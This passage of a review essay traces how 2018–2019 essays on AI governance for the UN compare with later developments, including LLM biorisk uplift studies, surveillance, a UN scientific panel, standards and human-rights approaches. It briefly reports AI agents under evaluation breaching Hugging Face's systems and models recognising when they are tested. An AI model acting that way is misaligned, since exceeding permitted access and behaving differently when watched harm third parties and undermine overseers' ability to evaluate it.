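Since 2019 the debate has moved to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, which Pauwels did not discuss. LLMs might weaken SIPRI's main reassurance by supplying some of the expertise that attackers lack.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) gave two sceptical replies. It argued that the public models of the time gave no meaningful help in planning a biological attack beyond what the internet offered, and a US national commission on biotechnology had reached much the same conclusion that January. It also pointed out that an attacker needs more than information to cause harm. Someone has to physically make and release a biological agent, and there was little research on how much access to better information raises the chance of that.

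The first reply has become less convincing. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. The effect on real weapons was still unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the key evidence secret and researchers cannot legally test the most dangerous steps.

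A year later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much LLMs help novices. The novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). The LLMs often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the LLMs.

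Laboratory work also depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices in a physical lab. It found no significant difference between novices with LLMs and those with only the internet in completing the full series of tasks, though the LLM group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

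Overall, this research supports Pauwels's general point that AI would spread dangerous knowledge to more people. The sceptics' second reply still applies, because a novice who answers more questions correctly may still fail in the laboratory. Pauwels's specific scenario of sabotaged drug factories and hijacked laboratories remains conjecture.

### The case of surveillance and manipulation

Pauwels had stronger evidence when she wrote about personal data. Her United Nations article described "affective computing", in which algorithms analyse people's emotions and try to influence them. A talking doll called My Friend Cayla sent children's voices and emotional data to the cloud, which led to a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and a ban in Germany. A company was using wireless sensors to monitor its workers' brain waves. In China, the authorities had collected photographs and saliva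 samples from 5,000 school students, without informed consent, for a database of faces and genes.

She feared that firms and governments would combine such data and use it to steer private behaviour. The UN would then find it harder to protect human rights, because companies owned most of the data and understood the algorithms better than UN staff did. She suggested that the UN might have to rethink how it monitors the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She also expected "cyber-colonization", in which a powerful country uses AI and biotechnology to understand and perhaps control another country's population.

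Pauwels's examples show that companies and governments were collecting very intimate data, but not that anyone could use it to control people. She was quick to assume that the systems would do what their developers intended. A camera can record a face without revealing what the person feels, and a firm that sells emotion analysis has an incentive to exaggerate how well it works.

She made a similar leap about false information. In her 2019 World Economic Forum article, she recalled that rumours of child abduction on Facebook and WhatsApp had led to more than 30 deaths in India in the summer of 2018. She then warned that high-quality forgeries could set ethnic or religious groups against one another. The deaths are strong evidence that false stories can get people killed, but they offer little evidence about AI because ordinary messages had been enough to spread the rumours.

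A later breach bore out Pauwels's concern about genetic data. Fouad described how hackers obtained ancestry data on seven million customers of the testing company 23andMe. Some of it, about Ashkenazi Jews, was then offered for sale at $1 to $10 per account, so anyone who wanted to target an ethnic group could have bought it. Fouad thought that researchers preoccupied with spectacular attacks paid too little attention to such breaches. Pauwels had written about both, but her 2019 article gave more prominence to the attack with the drug-resistant germ.

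### What she wanted the UN to do

Pauwels directed most of her advice at the UN's efforts to prevent conflicts and other crises. In December 2018, when she also held a seminar for UN political staff, she proposed that UN bodies study where technology was heading, negotiate rules, and develop standards and oversight. She wanted the UN to act as a bridge between countries that lead in technology and those that have to rely on technology made elsewhere.

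In her report, Pauwels gave priority to foresight, which means working through several possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for more than one. She proposed a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence, in which a team inside the UN would bring together governments, companies and others. They would use a shared method to write scenarios, identify who needed to be involved, and find responsible ways to use new technology to prevent crises.

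She also thought that poorer countries would be among the first targets, because they had weak defences and little say over the technology. She suggested that richer states share data, skills, technology and security practices with them. In her 2019 World Economic Forum article, she also proposed that governments and companies build early warning systems for forged data, and called for better public understanding of cybersecurity and biotechnology.

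Pauwels based her case for the observatory on the claim that the UN was poorly placed because it deals with states. This does not quite follow, because governments can regulate the laboratories and companies on their territory, and treaties can oblige them to do so. Regulation becomes difficult when governments are unwilling or unable to act. She gave better reasons to expect this when she noted that nationalism was growing and that powerful states might resist any UN role, especially in military uses of AI. But those reasons also count against an observatory, which would need the cooperation of the same states and companies and would have no power to make anyone act on its scenarios.

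The report's most direct critics shared much of Pauwels's diagnosis. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) counted the report among several works that relied on scenarios and offered only a "cursory overview" of governance. They instead reviewed the treaties and institutions for each danger. Biological warfare had a cluster of dedicated rules, often of questionable effectiveness, while cyberwarfare had almost none at the international level. No central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response. This supports Pauwels's complaint that governments and institutions handled connected technologies separately. Rhodes and Kemp also recommended that the UN build its capacity for foresight.

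The UN has since done some of this work. Its first global risk report, described in IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, drew on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. Respondents placed both harm from AI and biological risks among the 11 dangers that they considered very important and thought the world was least prepared for. The report put the two dangers in separate groups, one technological and the other societal. UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, also held a foresight session where staff demonstrated a horizon-scanning tool, due for release across the UN system in December 2025. The tool covers only part of what Pauwels proposed, since she also wanted companies and governments to work on the scenarios together.

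## What did the essays ask for, and what came of it?

Unlike Pauwels, who proposed a new observatory, most of the other contributors wanted the UN and its member states to apply familiar tools to AI, such as scientific assessment, technical standards and human rights law. The UN has since taken up much of this, although it is hard to show that the essays played a part.

### A scientific panel

Miailhe feared that competition between states and companies would set off a race to the bottom in AI safety and ethics. He also thought countries would find it hard to agree on common rules because they accept different risks. In a 2017 survey by PwC, people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let an AI robot perform major surgery on them.

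Miailhe's remedy was a shared base of facts. He wanted a body for AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments and had laid the foundations for the Paris Agreement. He did not want an exact copy, because critics had faulted the IPCC for stating its degrees of certainty imprecisely, leaving too much to value judgments, and neglecting political, ethical and cultural differences. He also wanted closer scrutiny of "grey literature", or work published outside scientific journals, because writing on AI ranged from reports by national academies to scaremongering. The new panel would also have to be more open to civil society, "without imploding".

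Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere for themselves, but the companies that build the most advanced AI decide how much of it outsiders may examine. Miailhe did not discuss this weakness in the comparison.

Miailhe credited the idea of a panel to President Emmanuel Macron, who had proposed one in March 2018. France and Canada had announced plans for it about two weeks before Miailhe's essay appeared. Their plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States but not China. Its secretariat was at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rather than at the UN. The partnership's experts worked on separate projects, such as a report advising governments on AI and climate change, so it never produced the regular global assessment that Miailhe had described.

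The UN reached that point through a different process. According to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*, an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel, a global fund for AI and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, but not a new agency. Governments committed to the panel in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created it the following year.

The panel's 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve for three years. They first met in March 2026. On 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report that AI was advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern it. The report was meant to give governments a common starting point at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's web page, *Preliminary Report*, lists a second Dialogue for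 May 2027 in New York.

The UN panel is much less intergovernmental than the IPCC, where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Its members serve in a personal capacity and decide for themselves what to publish. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the dispute behind this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Miailhe had not said whether governments should approve the reports. Because they don't, the panel avoids the disputes that have slowed the IPCC, but governments can more easily ignore its findings.

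It also makes the panel faster than the IPCC, whose cycles take six or seven years. The panel reports annually and can issue briefs in between. It announced its first brief on 21 September 2026, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released an unedited version, and Oweke noted that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

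The panel has dealt with only some of the flaws that Miailhe listed. It did well on cultural differences, describing, for example, how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel did less well at conveying how certain its findings are. It named seven areas, including AI's effects on jobs, where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. But its members declared only broad agreement with the report as a whole, so readers cannot tell how many of them agree with a particular finding.

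The 386 references include many preprints, as well as news stories, company blog posts and an article by the consultancy McKinsey. Several works appear twice, perhaps because the panel had only three months. The panel could hardly have left out the companies' own material because, as it pointed out, even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, although governments had widely agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry.

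Miailhe wanted a panel with a much broader mandate than that of the Geneva group on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly gave the panel a broad mandate but limited it to non-military matters, so the panel cannot assess the weapons Garcia wrote about.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is closer in size to what Miailhe had in mind. The countries at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. The report covers only general-purpose AI, whereas the UN panel also looks at matters such as schools, farming and children's rights.

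### Technical standards

Cihon thought that the French-Canadian panel and the OECD's new AI principles would struggle to involve people outside government, win over the most important states and keep pace with the technology. He argued that international standards bodies could help with all three. Companies, academics and officials negotiate these bodies' standards, and hundreds of thousands of companies in more than 170 countries had implemented environmental standards at considerable expense.

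China was also taking part, which was unusual for an international effort on AI. Two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, had set up a joint AI committee, SC 42, and both China and the United States wanted to lead it. They settled on an American secretariat, a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei as chair, and a first meeting in Beijing.

Cihon added that a standard normally takes no more than four years to publish, while the OECD's privacy principles took nearly 40 years to gain real force. This comparison is too favorable to standards, because publishing a rule is much easier than enforcing it. Cihon admitted that most standards are voluntary and that malicious actors could disregard them. He also expected businesses to prioritize the standards they needed for trade, so safety standards might come late or never. Rivalry between states could make developing standards even harder.

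A working group of more than 40 UN entities took a similar view of standards in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). They argued that standards could influence AI products through specifications for explainability, robustness and fail-safe design.

In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel was more critical, listing SC 42 among several forums it called "thematic, partial and ad hoc". AI developers still decided for themselves when a model was too dangerous to release, without standardised tests or outside verification. There was also no common standard for studying how people use AI models while protecting their privacy. The gap in safety testing fits Cihon's warning, since a test that might delay a product does little to help a company sell it.

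### Rights, taxes and accountability

Pielemeier, a former US State Department official, argued that human rights law offered agreed norms, a common language, and courts and UN bodies that could examine AI. He conceded that states disagree about what particular rights mean, but thought they would disagree even more if they started from something less established. He also thought human rights could guide people through trade-offs, which Canca later denied.

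Human rights law mainly binds states, and usually within their own territory, but private companies make many of the important decisions about AI. Pielemeier's response to this problem was that the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies a responsibility to respect rights. This is only a partial answer because those principles are voluntary.

The UN system now takes much the same position. The white paper's first recommendation was to anchor AI governance in international law, including human rights law. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a regional human rights body, also adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy. People harmed by AI systems may still find these rights hard to enforce. The UN's scientific panel found that many systems used in decisions about people are too opaque for courts to easily hold anyone responsible.

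Medhora also wanted universal ethical rules for algorithms, along the lines of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His example was a recruitment tool that Amazon had just abandoned. The tool, trained on ten years of applications mostly from men, marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which comes close to his proposal and, like the Universal Declaration, is a non-binding standard.

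Medhora's other two paths were economic. He expected the profits from AI to go to a few multinational firms, and wanted governments to tax those profits and work together to stop firms from moving them abroad. He also argued that AI would close the usual route out of poverty. Since the industrial revolution, countries had grown richer by starting with simple manufacturing and moving up to more complex industries, but machines might now do the simple manufacturing.

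The UN's scientific panel shared the first worry, noting that countries that rely on taxing labour could run short of money if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of a few firms. It did not recommend a tax, because its mandate excludes policy advice. It wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. Medhora was too sure that the old route to development had closed. Eight years later, the panel could not say what AI would do to labour markets. One study found that employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

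Bryson argued that nobody can trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers and software is nobody's peer. She thought nobody should need to trust it either, because engineers can build AI so that its makers have to answer for it. After every death caused by a driverless car, she wrote, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. She wanted all software companies to keep similar records of their code, data and testing, and to be liable for damage unless they could prove they had taken due care.

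She opposed legal personhood for AI for the same reason. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that would suffer in that way. She called AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company" because a company could blame its software and escape punishment.

Later research has undermined part of Bryson's argument. She wrote that people can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, "and only that task". By 2026 the panel saw no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and reported that some models may recognise when someone is testing them. These findings strengthen her case for liability, because companies are releasing products whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. The panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity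 practices, the sort of carelessness she wanted the law to punish.

Salvaggio (2026) has since made a similar point in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and he objected that this leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He feared that governments would copy the omission into their policies. He approved of one passage, in which the panel traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

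Bryson has also come to oppose some of the universal rules that other contributors wanted. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (2024), her response to the UN advisory body's interim report, she wrote that seeking global consensus on many of its values seemed "an unnecessary violence against sovereignty". She thought differences between legal systems made the world more resilient and inventive.

### The UN's own use of AI

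Masood and Waehlisch saw AI as a tool for UN peacemakers. Software that could interpret local dialects might monitor radio, television and social media and give early warning of hate speech. Satellite and drone images could show where land was sinking, a sign that groundwater was running out and that people might soon fight over water. Chatbots could ask thousands of people at once what they thought of a proposed peace deal. The two officials wanted humans to keep making the decisions, but were surprised by how many of those decisions still rested on intuition alone.

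They did not mention privacy, or what might happen if a government or armed group got hold of the answers. The chatbots might also mislead a mediator. As the authors noted, the UN often works where few people have internet access, so an online survey could miss many of the people the peace would affect.

Kong and colleagues were more cautious. They advised UN agencies to judge each new technology against the agency's mission, and to notice which story about AI was influencing them: fear, hope, or entrepreneurs' wish to be free of regulation. Their example was a prototype HIV test that plugs into a smartphone and gives a result in 15 minutes. It seemed likely to be at least as accurate as existing home tests, but it might also expose a person's HIV status to whoever obtained the data, so UNAIDS had to ask whether it was better than a simple offline test. Kong and colleagues also wanted every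 agency to adopt its own AI policy.

Internal policies mattered because national laws on AI do not apply to the UN, as Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues pointed out in *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By then, UN bodies were using AI to identify aid recipients and predict refugee arrivals. The UN system had published principles for its own use of AI in 2022, and Fournier-Tombs and colleagues thought the next step was to work out how to apply them. In 2024, five years after Kong and her co-authors had asked for internal policies, the white paper was still recommending that UN entities "put in place or update" them.

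### Did the essays make a difference?

The best-documented contact between the platform and UN staff is a seminar Pauwels gave for the Department of Political Affairs on 3 December 2018. According to the summary by the United Nations (2018), she warned that someone could fake a video of a candidate taking a bribe. The summary described the platform as a place where researchers, officials and companies could work together on policy. When Masood and Waehlisch's essay came out four months later, they worked in the same department, which had been renamed. They mentioned neither Pauwels nor the seminar, and wrote that the UN's work on AI for peace had already begun.

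The essays by serving officials are also weak evidence of influence. They show that people inside the UN used the platform, but those people may have brought ideas from their offices to the platform rather than taken ideas from it back to their offices.

Bryson has since contributed to the UN's public consultations on AI. Her *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* asked the Global Dialogue to put human accountability first and to treat AI as a designed product. She also wanted "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. She suggested that the UN help negotiate treaties to share the revenue of global digital services such as web search, an idea close to Medhora's. There is no sign that the scientific panel took her advice on existential threats, since it devoted its first brief to the risk of losing control of AI.

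Citations offer even less support. UNU-CPR published the 2023 paper by Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, yet none of the paper's first 28 footnotes refers to the platform. Those footnotes include the sources for its overview of proposals for governing AI, in which Fournier-Tombs and colleagues attributed the idea of IPCC-style assessments to recent work, citing publications from 2023. They did cite a report by The Future Society, which Miailhe co-founded, that is hosted on the Global Partnership's website. The five-page summary of the white paper does not mention the essays either, though summaries seldom name their sources. It is unclear whether the UN advisory body drew on the essays for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

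The scientific panel's preliminary report cites none of the platform's essays in its 386 references, which is the strongest evidence against the essays having influenced it. The report does cite later research papers that Cihon and another contributor, David Danks, helped to write. Three United Nations University staff members helped edit and draft the report, but they answered to the panel on the report's content.

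Official reports rarely cite blog posts, so officials may have read the essays and absorbed their ideas without saying so. But similar proposals are poor evidence of this, because the same ideas were available from many other sources. Macron had proposed the panel before Miailhe wrote about it, and Cihon was describing committees that were already at work. Pielemeier named five publications on AI and human rights from the second half of 2018 alone, one of them by a UN special rapporteur. Some contributors can be linked to later UN work, but mainly through other things they did, such as Bryson's replies to consultations and Cihon's research.
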